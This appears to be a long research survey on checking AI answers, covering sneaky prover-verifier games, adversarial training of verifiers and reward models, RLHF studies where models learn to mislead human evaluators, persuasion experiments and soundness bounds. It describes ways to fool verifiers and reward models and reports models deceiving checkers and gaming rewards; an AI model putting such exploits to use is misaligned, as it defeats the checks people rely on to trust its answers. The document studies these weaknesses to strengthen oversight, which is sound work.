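A verifier that relies on style can have a low false acceptance rate when the tester measures it with the prover from training. Suppose the sneaky role opens 95% of its wrong solutions with the words "Let us define", and the helpful role never does. A verifier could reject every solution with this opening and accept everything else. Without checking any calculations, it would accept all of the helpful role's correct solutions and have a false acceptance rate of only 5%. A new sneaky prover could raise that rate to 100% just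 by dropping the opening.

The tester can look for this problem before training a new prover. This verifier would accept all of the helpful role's natural errors, and it would reject the sneaky role's accidentally correct solutions whenever they had the telltale opening. Comparing the verifier's decisions across the two roles, separately for correct and wrong solutions, would reveal both patterns. However, a well-trained prover produces few wrong solutions in the helpful role and few correct ones in the sneaky role, so there would be little to compare.

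### From nonsense to a single slip

As the verifiers improved, the wrong solutions that fooled them changed too. In a problem from the end of round 0, John takes three exams in three hours. The first takes 45 minutes and the second takes twice as long. The first two therefore take 135 minutes, which leaves 45 of the 180 minutes for the third. The sneaky prover's solution instead goes as follows:

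- It adds 45 and 90 and gets 110.
- It converts three hours into 150 minutes.
- It subtracts 110 from 150 and gets 33.

All three calculations are wrong, and the last would be wrong even with correct inputs. The verifier still gave this solution a high score. The paint solution with the faulty division comes from the end of round 3 and contains only one such error.

Kirchner and colleagues measured the change by having GPT-4 rate the validity of short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. So more of each solution was sound, but each solution still contained a flaw that GPT-4 could detect.

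The progress was uneven, however. In another problem from the end of round 3, Bart burns 5 logs a day from November 1 to February 28, and each tree gives 75 logs. He burns 600 logs over those 120 days, so he needs 8 trees. The sneaky solution counts 11 days in November, subtracts 11 from 28 to get 14 days, and multiplies by 5 to get 70 logs. It then divides 70 by 75, gets 16.67 and rounds up to 17 trees. The verifier scored this solution highly as well, so even after several rounds it sometimes missed errors as crude as those in round 0.

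### Step checkers and judges

Kim and Lee's decoupled game is a close replication with small open models. It adds little evidence on robustness because they show the attack's progress for only two rounds and the two translators share weights.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a verifier that judges single steps of a solution. Like Self-Play Critic, their method has a generator that rewrites correct steps to make them wrong. The two models take turns learning, and the verifier keeps seeing errors from earlier versions of the generator so that it doesn't forget them. The errors became subtler here too. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces, later misread the rules, and eventually took a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

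The trained verifier agreed with human labels better than the alternatives, and solvers that used it to choose their steps were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than solvers that used the best other trained verifier. When Juneja and colleagues used the verifier's scores as a reward to train Gemma-3-12B, the model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when they rewarded only correct final answers. This kind of training gives a model some opportunity to exploit the verifier, but much less incentive to do so than a sneaky prover has.

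The verifier still missed errors that the generator seldom made. It accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where its conditions did not hold. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator was too weak to produce many errors about when a theorem applies. A verifier trained this way may therefore remain easy to fool with kinds of errors that its generator did not produce in training.

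Gupta and Joshi describe a more direct test, a repeated attack on judges that accept empty answers. Researchers searched for short strings that the judges wrongly accepted, fine-tuned the judges to reject them, and then searched again. Over ten training runs against a judge, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The median fell only from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement in the average came from preventing a few very bad runs. The second search found new strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. That is still a large improvement, since before fine-tuning such a search had found strings with acceptance rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. But testing only the old strings would have made the judges look much harder to fool than they were.

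### Reward models

Reward models score responses by how much people would like them, usually without a known right answer. In their adversarial training, a false acceptance is a poor response that outscores a better one.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to write such responses. They had no answer key, so they used a second reward model to tell which responses were poor. If R₁ is the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from the second model, the attacker's reward is

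R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, so the attacker earns most from responses that the second model scores very low. If R₁ is too low, the attacker gets a penalty.

The attack exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of the attacks had succeeded. But the method cannot find a poor response that both reward models score highly, which is the usual weakness of using a second model to check the first.

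Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the attacker's responses to the training data for a smaller reward model, retrained it from scratch and repeated the attack. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They also used the hardened model to train a chatbot in the ordinary way. The chatbot kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. The hardening therefore helped with more than the original attack, at least when the chatbot was not deliberately trained to find exploits.

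In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested hardened reward models against several kinds of attack, including one they had left out of training. In most of these attacks, a program repeatedly edits a poor response until it outscores a good one or reaches the limit of 512 steps, with 256 candidates per step. In the insertion attack, the program adds an irrelevant sentence to a good response and succeeds if the score goes up at all. The table compares a standard reward model with one trained on a combination of attacks.

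| Attack | Used in training? | Success on standard model | Success on hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits to letters and words | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Inserting an irrelevant sentence | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% |
| Word swaps suggested by another language model | No | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The attack left out of training succeeded almost as often as before, but the average number of steps it took rose from 49 to 83. With a limit of 60 steps, the hardened model might have looked much safer. Tamber and colleagues warn about this effect and set a high step limit to avoid it.

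Training on one kind of attack sometimes made another kind more successful. In models that rank search results, training on small edits raised the success rate of attacks that insert sentences from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.2%, but raised the success rate of the gradient-guided attack from 97.9% to 100%.

Transfer was better in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), which trains a detector, called the auditor, to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal activity while another model searches for new ones. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

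An attacker can also use text that isn't ordinary language, which Bukharin and colleagues' attacker could not easily do. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) scrambled a language model's vocabulary so that its fluent answers turned into meaningless text, then trained it on scores from a reward model that ranked first on a public benchmark. All 800 of the attacker's responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Random gibberish never did, so the attacker had to learn which gibberish scores well. The reward model had not been hardened by any of the methods above, but there is little reason to expect that adversarial training on readable responses would protect against such an attack.

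### What the training costs

A verifier can reject more wrong solutions simply by rejecting more solutions overall, including correct ones. The reward-model studies checked for this by measuring preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the better response higher. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 63.3% to 62.9% with Tamber and colleagues' combined training and rising from 83.3% to 84.0% on a standard benchmark with Bukharin and colleagues' method. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 adversarial responses made the resulting chatbot worse, perhaps because the responses were too alike. Their procedure, including the chatbot's training, took 672 hours of processor time instead of 224.

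Preference accuracy can hide a fall in the true acceptance rate, though, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose adversarial training lowers every score by 0.2. The verifier ranks all solutions as before, so its preference accuracy does not change. But if the threshold stays at 0.5, the verifier now rejects a correct solution that used to score 0.6. It also rejects wrong solutions that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7, so its false acceptance rate falls even though it is no better at telling right from wrong. To tell a real gain from added strictness, a tester has to adjust the thresholds so that the old and new verifiers have the same true acceptance rate, then attack each with a new prover.

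## Do errors that fool a small verifier also fool people?

A person often makes the final check on an answer, but researchers mostly train and test sneaky provers against models. One reason is time, since people spending 45 seconds on each solution would need 960 hours to judge the 76,800 in one of Lyu and colleagues' full training runs. Kirchner and colleagues also wanted to vary the gap in ability between prover and verifier, which is easier with models of different sizes. They hoped that solutions a small model can check would be easier for people to check too.

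A false acceptance rate measured on the small model is a useful guide to human errors only if people tend to accept the same wrong answers, not just a similar share of them. Suppose a verifier and a person each accept 10 of 100 wrong solutions. If they accept the same 10, a prover that learns to give only solutions that fool the verifier will also fool the person every time. If they accept none of the same solutions, that prover will never fool the person, although one trained against the person still could.

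Some errors that fool models would fool hardly anyone, such as a lone bracket given as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Beyond Belief* (2026) directly compares a model judge with people on errors that read like real answers. The judge accepted or rejected pieces of misinformation, and people rated how trustworthy they were. The correlation between the judge's scores and the average human ratings was only 0.222. In 46 pairs of items, the judge had accepted one and rejected the other, and two human raters agreed on which was more trustworthy. The raters chose the accepted item in 29 pairs (63%), which could be due to chance. A prover trained to fool the judge might weaken this correlation further by exploiting mistakes that only the judge makes.

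### The two human studies at OpenAI

Kirchner and colleagues showed solutions to grade-school mathematics problems to paid contractors, in a main study and an earlier pilot.

| | Main study | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75, with 4 later excluded for performing no better than chance | 10 |
| Time limit per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Provers tested | Helpful, trained only for correctness, and untrained | Mainly sneaky and trained on the verifier score alone |
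| Order | Solutions assigned at random | Earlier rounds first, over a month |

The main study collected 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the untrained prover's, which solved far fewer problems. They became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the prover trained only for correctness. Those solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

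This is good evidence that training with a small verifier can keep a helpful prover's solutions readable for people. But the main study included no sneaky solutions, so it does not show whether people accept the wrong answers that fool the verifier.

The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from the pilot, where contractors labelled a fairly high share of them correctly, but that share fell over the rounds as the errors became subtler. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" because everyone saw the rounds in the same order. Tiredness or carelessness over the month could explain most of the fall, or practice could have made it look smaller than it was. The result is plausible, but ten people judging in a fixed order cannot establish how large the fall was.

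If the fall is real, the rates at which people and models accept wrong answers can move in opposite directions. The verifiers became harder to fool over the same rounds that the sneaky prover's solutions became more convincing to people. When training rewarded only the verifier's score, the verifiers also became somewhat harder to fool, but how accurately people judged the solutions did not change significantly in the pilot.

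### From accuracy to a human false acceptance rate

Kirchner and colleagues report the contractors' accuracy, not their false acceptance rate. Each person in the main study saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, so accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. An accuracy of 75% could mean that people accept 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, or 60% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A rise to 80% could mean that people became better at spotting errors, or only that they became more willing to accept correct solutions.

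The balanced mix may also change how people judge. A person who keeps finding errors may become more suspicious, whereas a frozen model verifier that reads each solution separately is unaffected by earlier ones. One clinician in the *FindTheFlaws* project agreed with the model less often after learning that it was usually wrong. In ordinary use, where perhaps one solution in twenty is wrong, people may check less carefully and accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

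The time limit probably raises the false acceptance rate. The contractors could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and they were told to guess if time ran out. Suppose someone catches every error in the 60% of wrong solutions they finish reading and guesses evenly on the rest. They would accept 20% of the wrong solutions. If longer solutions mean they finish only 30%, they would accept 35%, even though the errors are no subtler. The length of the solutions may therefore be part of why people had trouble judging the prover trained only for correctness.

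Excluding problems for which a prover gave only correct or only wrong solutions could raise or lower the rate. It removes the hardest problems, where people might miss more errors, and the easiest ones, where a helpful prover makes no mistakes but a sneaky prover could still introduce one. The researchers took at most one wrong solution per prover and problem, so a problem that the prover got wrong once in 128 attempts counted as much as one it got wrong 127 times.

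### Training on a stand-in for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually trains a model to score well with a reward model that imitates human judgements.

In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. One reward model was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and another on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs. In a trial run, student evaluators tended to write only two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

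For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct, and a rating above 50% counted as acceptance.

| Task and training reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
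| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each row, so the increase does not come from the trained model failing on different questions. Training barely improved the models' accuracy. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose and false acceptance increased much less. The researchers had dismissed some evaluators after a practice phase, including readers who blindly agreed with the model, so less careful people might accept even more wrong answers.

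The programming result shows that errors can carry over from a simple automatic check to people. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The automatic reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. The reward and the students relied on similar simple tests, so wrong programs that passed one set also tended to pass the other. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which made the students depend more on testing.

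Wen and colleagues describe this deception as unintended. Nobody told the model to be wrong, and the reward never required a wrong answer. A sneaky prover, by contrast, is assigned its role and usually loses reward for answering correctly. A method that reads a model's internal activity had earlier distinguished almost perfectly between correct and incorrect programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A detector that works on a sneaky prover may therefore miss errors that a model was never asked to make.

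Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the training resembled normal practice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full passages to both the trained model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason first, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study.

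The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training still stands. Neither the model nor its reward model could usually identify the right answer, so the training mostly rewarded convincing arguments. People who could read the whole passage also found those arguments more convincing. The original experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a model is optimized to persuade than about ordinary RLHF.

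### Arguing people out of the right answer

More recent studies tell a model to argue for a wrong answer instead of training it to do so. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science and probability, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The model argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

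Their third experiment had 420 participants. The last discussion was about the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The model argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 42% of the people who talked with it. A one-line message naming the wrong answer persuaded only 17%, so the conversation accounted for much of the effect.

A person's false acceptance rate also depends on what they have learned about the prover. Some participants learned the right answer after each discussion. Among those who did, 67% accepted the model's final, wrong answer when it had been right four times, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times. Without this feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Because earlier answers can affect later judgments, testers have another reason to randomize the order of solutions.

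People could partly tell true answers from false ones when they had some relevant knowledge. The first two experiments each began with a discussion of a question people felt sure about. Among those who disagreed with the model, 84% switched when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The first experiment ended with the questions people were least sure about, where 76% switched to a true answer and 82% to a false one. All these figures exclude people who already held the answer the model was defending, so an overall false acceptance rate could be higher.

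### The same arguments for people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and weaker AI judges in the same two formats. The claims were about unfamiliar technologies, such as 3D-printed organs. In one format, Claude Opus 4.5 defended an assigned claim, true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. In the other, two copies of the model debated opposing claims.

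With a single advocate, people's accuracy did not change meaningfully, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. If the advocate defended true and false claims equally often, people accepted false claims 2.5 percentage points more often than true ones. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, judging without assigned beliefs, fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. Under the same assumption, it still accepted true claims 53 points more often than false ones, probably because it had already learned many of the answers. A tester who used Sonnet 4 in place of these people would greatly overestimate their ability to reject false claims.

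The two kinds of judge also responded differently to debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, so the effect of a format can differ even between two models. Some of the human gain may be a return towards chance, since people started below 50%. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one advocate. The single advocate tended to make them more confident whether or not they were right.

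Showing people the case for and against an answer may help even without a debate. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that a model's explanations led people to accept more of its answers. Explanations that gave both sides led to the lowest "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is a different measure from the false acceptance rate.

Letting people discuss a debate with other models helped less. After reading a debate, some of Carro and colleagues' participants discussed it with two models, each assigned to defend one of the claims. Their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance. None of the participants were experts in the technologies, and experts might reject more of the false claims. But experts make mistakes too. In *FindTheFlaws*, the best model was much better than a single clinician at telling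 correct medical solutions from flawed ones.

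## What does a low measured rate guarantee?

A sneaky prover that gets wrong answers accepted shows that the verifier has a weakness. If the prover fails, the tester learns only that it did not find a weakness within its attack budget. Apart from sampling and labelling errors, the rate measured with any one prover is therefore only a lower bound on the soundness error, which is the worst-case rate over the whole class of provers. If three attacks on a verifier reach rates of 2%, 5% and 9%, its soundness error is at least 9% and could be as high as 100%, and a fourth attack with a rate of 1% would not narrow that range.

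To call the verifier sound, a tester needs an upper bound on how often any prover in the class can get it to accept a wrong answer. More attacks do not establish that bound unless they cover the whole class. Otherwise, the tester needs an argument that applies to every prover in the class, including those that nobody has trained.

### Why an attack can fail against a weak verifier

A measured rate may be low because the prover was trained with a poor reward. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, the correctness-gated reward apparently stopped working in an earlier round than the other two rewards. A tester who had tried only that reward might have concluded too soon that the verifiers were robust.

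The attack may also be too short to find a weakness in the verifier. If a prover gives a certain kind of wrong answer only once in a million attempts, a run as long as those of Lyu and colleagues has about a 7% chance of producing it even once, and training cannot reinforce an answer the prover never gives. A reward that rises as the prover gets closer to the weakness would help, but a verifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide one.

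Low ability is another reason, as became clear when Rajan's newer attacker succeeded on many coding tasks where the older one had failed.

Finally, the prover may not try to deceive the verifier. Developers train most chat models to be honest, so a model told to play the sneaky role may refuse, make its error obvious or give the right answer anyway. Obvious errors lower the measured false acceptance rate without making the verifier any better. A tester cannot tell from the rate alone whether the prover could not find a convincing error or did not try to.

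A tester can check for these problems by running the attack on a verifier with a known weakness, such as one altered to accept any solution with a faulty division. If the prover misses that weakness, its failure to fool other verifiers is weak evidence that they are reliable. Finding it shows that the attack can detect at least one kind of weakness, though others may be harder to find.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in a model family. They interpret their results as showing that it generally takes more computing power to train a prover that fools the later verifiers. That is useful to know if attackers have limited resources and use similar methods, but less reassuring if someone could find a method that needs less computing power.

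### What a perfect attacker would guarantee

Kirchner and colleagues also prove a result about every prover, but for an idealized version of their game. The verifier first commits to a rule that scores every possible solution from 0 to 1. The helpful and sneaky provers, which can each be any function from problems to solutions, then choose the best replies to that rule. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the provers cannot earn more by changing their replies, and the verifier cannot do better by committing to another rule.

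According to the theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they form such an equilibrium with some sneaky prover. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier scores each of its solutions 1. Soundness means that the verifier scores every wrong solution 0, whichever prover wrote it. The theorem assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one wrong solution. It also assumes the two conditions on the reward from the section on training, that fit comes first and that a higher score then increases the reward.

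One direction of the proof is short. If the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound, the helpful prover earns the highest possible reward. The verifier scores all of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions 0, but correct solutions would earn the sneaky prover even less. The verifier is right about every solution it receives, so its loss is zero. None of the three can therefore gain by changing strategy.

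For the other direction, suppose the three are in equilibrium but the verifier gives some wrong solution a score above 0, such as 0.81 for the $100 solution to the paint problem. The verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, so it must be right about whatever the sneaky prover submits. On the paint problem, the sneaky prover must therefore be submitting either a correct solution or a wrong one that scores 0. It could earn more by switching to the $100 solution and keeping its other answers the same. So it was not giving its best reply, which contradicts equilibrium. A similar argument proves completeness, because a helpful prover that gives a wrong solution could replace it with a correct one.

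In one step of the proof, the sneaky prover changes one answer and nothing else. This step needs an unrestricted prover, whose answer to one problem doesn't constrain its answers to others. In a neural network, all the answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes the $100 solution more likely may also change answers to thousands of other problems and may lower the total reward. Training can therefore settle at a point where no small change to the weights increases the total reward, even though the verifier would accept the $100 solution.

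In the theorem, the prover's best reply can also be a wrong solution that a real prover would almost never sample. Kirchner and colleagues note that language models can represent only some possible functions, and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. They aim instead for an approximate, local equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss is zero at equilibrium. This is true if the verifier can be any function, since it could then judge every solution correctly. A small model may be unable to do that, and its best available rule may still accept some wrong solutions.

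If the sneaky prover always gave its best reply, a verifier that it could not fool would be sound. A trained prover may miss a reply that would work, so its failure to fool the verifier does not show that the verifier is sound.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day criticize the protocol that Kirchner and colleagues took from Anil and colleagues. In this protocol, the prover sends one message, and the verifier decides without asking questions. The equivalence that Anil and colleagues proved also assumes that some verifier can be right every time without using randomness, which means that verifier's soundness error is exactly zero.

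Under this assumption, interactive proofs lose much of their power. A verifier that can ask questions over several rounds and tolerate a small soundness error can handle every problem in the class PSPACE. If the error must be zero, it can handle only problems in NP, where every true statement has a proof short enough to read and check directly. Computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

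The equivalence also fails once the verifier is allowed some errors. Hammond and Adam-Day give an example in which the verifier accepts every true statement and accepts a false one with probability at most 5/8. This is a valid proof system, but it is not an equilibrium, because the prover could change its message for one false statement and raise the chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 without lowering it for any true statement.

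These results concern yes-or-no problems, while Kirchner and colleagues let the prover choose which solution to defend. But their theorem also requires zero soundness error, and their verifier cannot ask questions either.

Hammond and Adam-Day propose an alternative called "nip", for neural interactive proof, in which the prover and verifier exchange messages over several rounds and the losses depend on the worst inputs instead of the average. They prove that, whenever a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system exactly when their strategies are an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier as leader.

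That equilibrium is hard to reach because training has to reduce the loss on the worst input, which may not be in the training data. Hammond and Adam-Day show that minimizing the average loss on enough examples also nearly minimizes the worst-case loss, but only under two regularity conditions that do not always hold.

One of their experiments shows why questions help. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) were the same apart from the labels on their points. It can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover to find the matching point in the other, which it can't do when only the prover sends messages. Verifiers learned to recognize matching pairs almost perfectly with the new protocol, while the one-message protocol brought no improvement.

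In a harder test, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which judged Python programs with and without planted bugs. The new protocol raised accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. To estimate worst-case performance, the researchers tested each program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols did better on this measure than the verifier alone. But the count covers only the test programs and the trained provers, so the verifier could still do worse on other programs or against other provers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

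### Random checks that no prover can influence

Zhang and colleagues obtain an upper bound without training or testing any prover. In their main example, a language model produces a conference schedule along with a claim that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement for the schedule, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. The organizer then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

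Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. Each draw misses the violation with probability 19/20, or 0.95. Persuasive replies cannot change this, because the model controls neither the draw nor the records. This probability is called a false-pass bound, and for a list of J requirements it is 1 − 1/J.

The organizer accepts the schedule only if it passes every check. At most 95% of reviews of a false claim survive the first check, at most 95% of those survive the second, and so on. With n checks,

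false acceptance rate ≤ 0.95ⁿ.

The rate is 5.1% after 58 independent checks and falls below 5%, to 4.8%, after 59. The bounds multiply even if the checks are not independent, provided each bound holds whatever has happened earlier in the conversation. Under that condition, a model cannot exceed the combined bound by adapting its replies to previous questions.

Random drawing is a poor method for a list this short, because checking all 20 requirements once would settle the question. It is useful when checking everything would take too much work and each random check has a good chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues report that a list of 100 requirements would take 332 random checks to reach 5% if the organizer does each check correctly 90% of the time. They also note that going through the list once would be enough if nobody made mistakes.

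Follow-up questions further increase the number of rounds needed. The organizer may want to ask them when a reply looks suspicious, but their chance of exposing a conflict is unknown. If only a fifth of the questions are drawn at random, the same guarantee for 100 requirements takes 1,663 rounds.

### Allowing for mistakes by the person who checks

In practice, a person may misread a record and pass a check that should have failed. If q is the false-pass bound for a perfectly executed check, and the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

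1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check passes. In the schedule with 20 requirements, a c of 0.9 raises the bound from 0.95 to 0.955, and the organizer needs 66 checks instead of 59. The effect on true claims is much larger. The review rejects a claim at the first failed check, and a mistake could make a check of a valid schedule fail. A true claim is therefore guaranteed only a 0.9⁶⁶ chance, or about 0.1%, of passing all 66 checks.

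Checks that are more likely to expose an error avoid this problem. Suppose a model claims that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. In Freivalds' check, the verifier chooses a random set of C's columns, including each with probability one half, and adds them up. It can find the sum of the same columns in the true product from A and B without computing the whole product. If the two sums differ, C is wrong.

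For example, suppose the true product has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), but the prover gives (2, 1) and (4, 5). The error is in the second column, so the check finds it whenever the random set includes that column, which is half the time. Spreading errors over several columns, so that they might cancel, does not help the prover. Whatever the verifier has chosen for the other columns, including a wrong column gives a different gap between the two sums than leaving it out. The gap can be zero for at most one of those two choices, so a wrong product passes at most half the time.

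Five perfectly executed checks would accept a wrong product at most 1/32 of the time, or 3.1%. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect of imperfect checking for 20-by-20 matrices, assuming that a person carries out each random check correctly just over 99% of the time and that the model gives an adequate reply 99% of the time. They compared this with a person who multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort and gets the right answer 93.8% of the time. The targets were to accept at most 5% of wrong products and at least 90% of correct ones.

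| Method | Upper bound on false acceptance | Lower bound on true acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets. With six, the person has less effort to spend on each check, and the bound on true acceptance falls below 90%.

The comparison depends on assumed reliabilities that nobody has measured. If direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assumed, its bound on false acceptance would fall to 3.4%, and it would meet both targets too. The mathematics guarantees the one-half chance of exposing an error, but it doesn't guarantee that a person will carry out the check correctly.

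### Why the deception tests do not estimate the bound

The stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, which gave rates of 6.1% and 9.1%, used only two ways of instructing a model to deceive, while the bound has to hold for every possible strategy. The verifier also chose its own questions instead of drawing them at random from a fixed list, and it could accept an answer without asking any. No person took part, so the tests provide no estimate of c.

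Sedoc and colleagues state that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to ordinary language models. A language model acting as the verifier can miss a flawed argument or reject a sound one, especially when the subject is near the limit of its knowledge. Multiplying probabilities over 12 rounds does not give a bound on the chance of accepting a wrong answer, because the chance that a question will expose one is unknown.

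Breaking a solution into steps does not solve this by itself. If a verifier judges randomly drawn steps of the paint solution but always overlooks errors in division, its c for the division step is zero, and it will accept the $100 solution no matter how many checks it makes. High average reliability across steps or people is not enough, because Zhang and colleagues require c to hold for every reply a prover might give, including accurate replies arranged to make the check harder. For a learned verifier, finding such a c is another soundness problem, though perhaps an easier one because each step is smaller.

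Random checks therefore suit claims that are definitely true or false and can be checked against fixed records or calculations. Each check must have a known chance of exposing an error, and the verifier must be able to carry it out. Random checks do not suit contested judgements, creative work or, in general, claims about what a program does on every possible input. For example, a random test will almost always miss a bug that affects one input in a billion.

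The guarantee also covers only one fixed claim. If a model submits 20 different false schedules, and the organizer has a 5% chance of accepting each, the chance that the organizer accepts at least one is about 64%. An organizer who expects repeated submissions needs a stricter limit for each review.

### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker comes close to being sound against every prover, however capable or deceptive, because a computer can check every step instead of a random sample. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the proof through the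 checker and declared full confidence in it the next day. People could therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or following its reasoning.

One remaining gap is that the formal statement may not capture what people meant. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and the checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The risk is greater when the prover also writes the statement, because it can choose one that looks right and is easy to prove.

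This gap is especially wide for software. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, explains that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. Designers cannot anticipate everything that might go wrong, so an application that meets its specification may still behave in unexpected ways that let attackers in.

The other gap is that the checker is a program and may contain bugs. In Lean, a small part called the kernel does the final checking, which limits how much code people have to trust. Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs, but that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so running a proof through several of them makes a false acceptance less likely.

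That protection is strongest against accidental errors. A prover rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof can exploit any bug it finds, just as it can with a learned verifier. To get past several kernels, it would need a flaw they share or a different flaw in each. This is much harder than fooling a language model, but if provers search for such flaws and fail, that is again evidence only about those provers.
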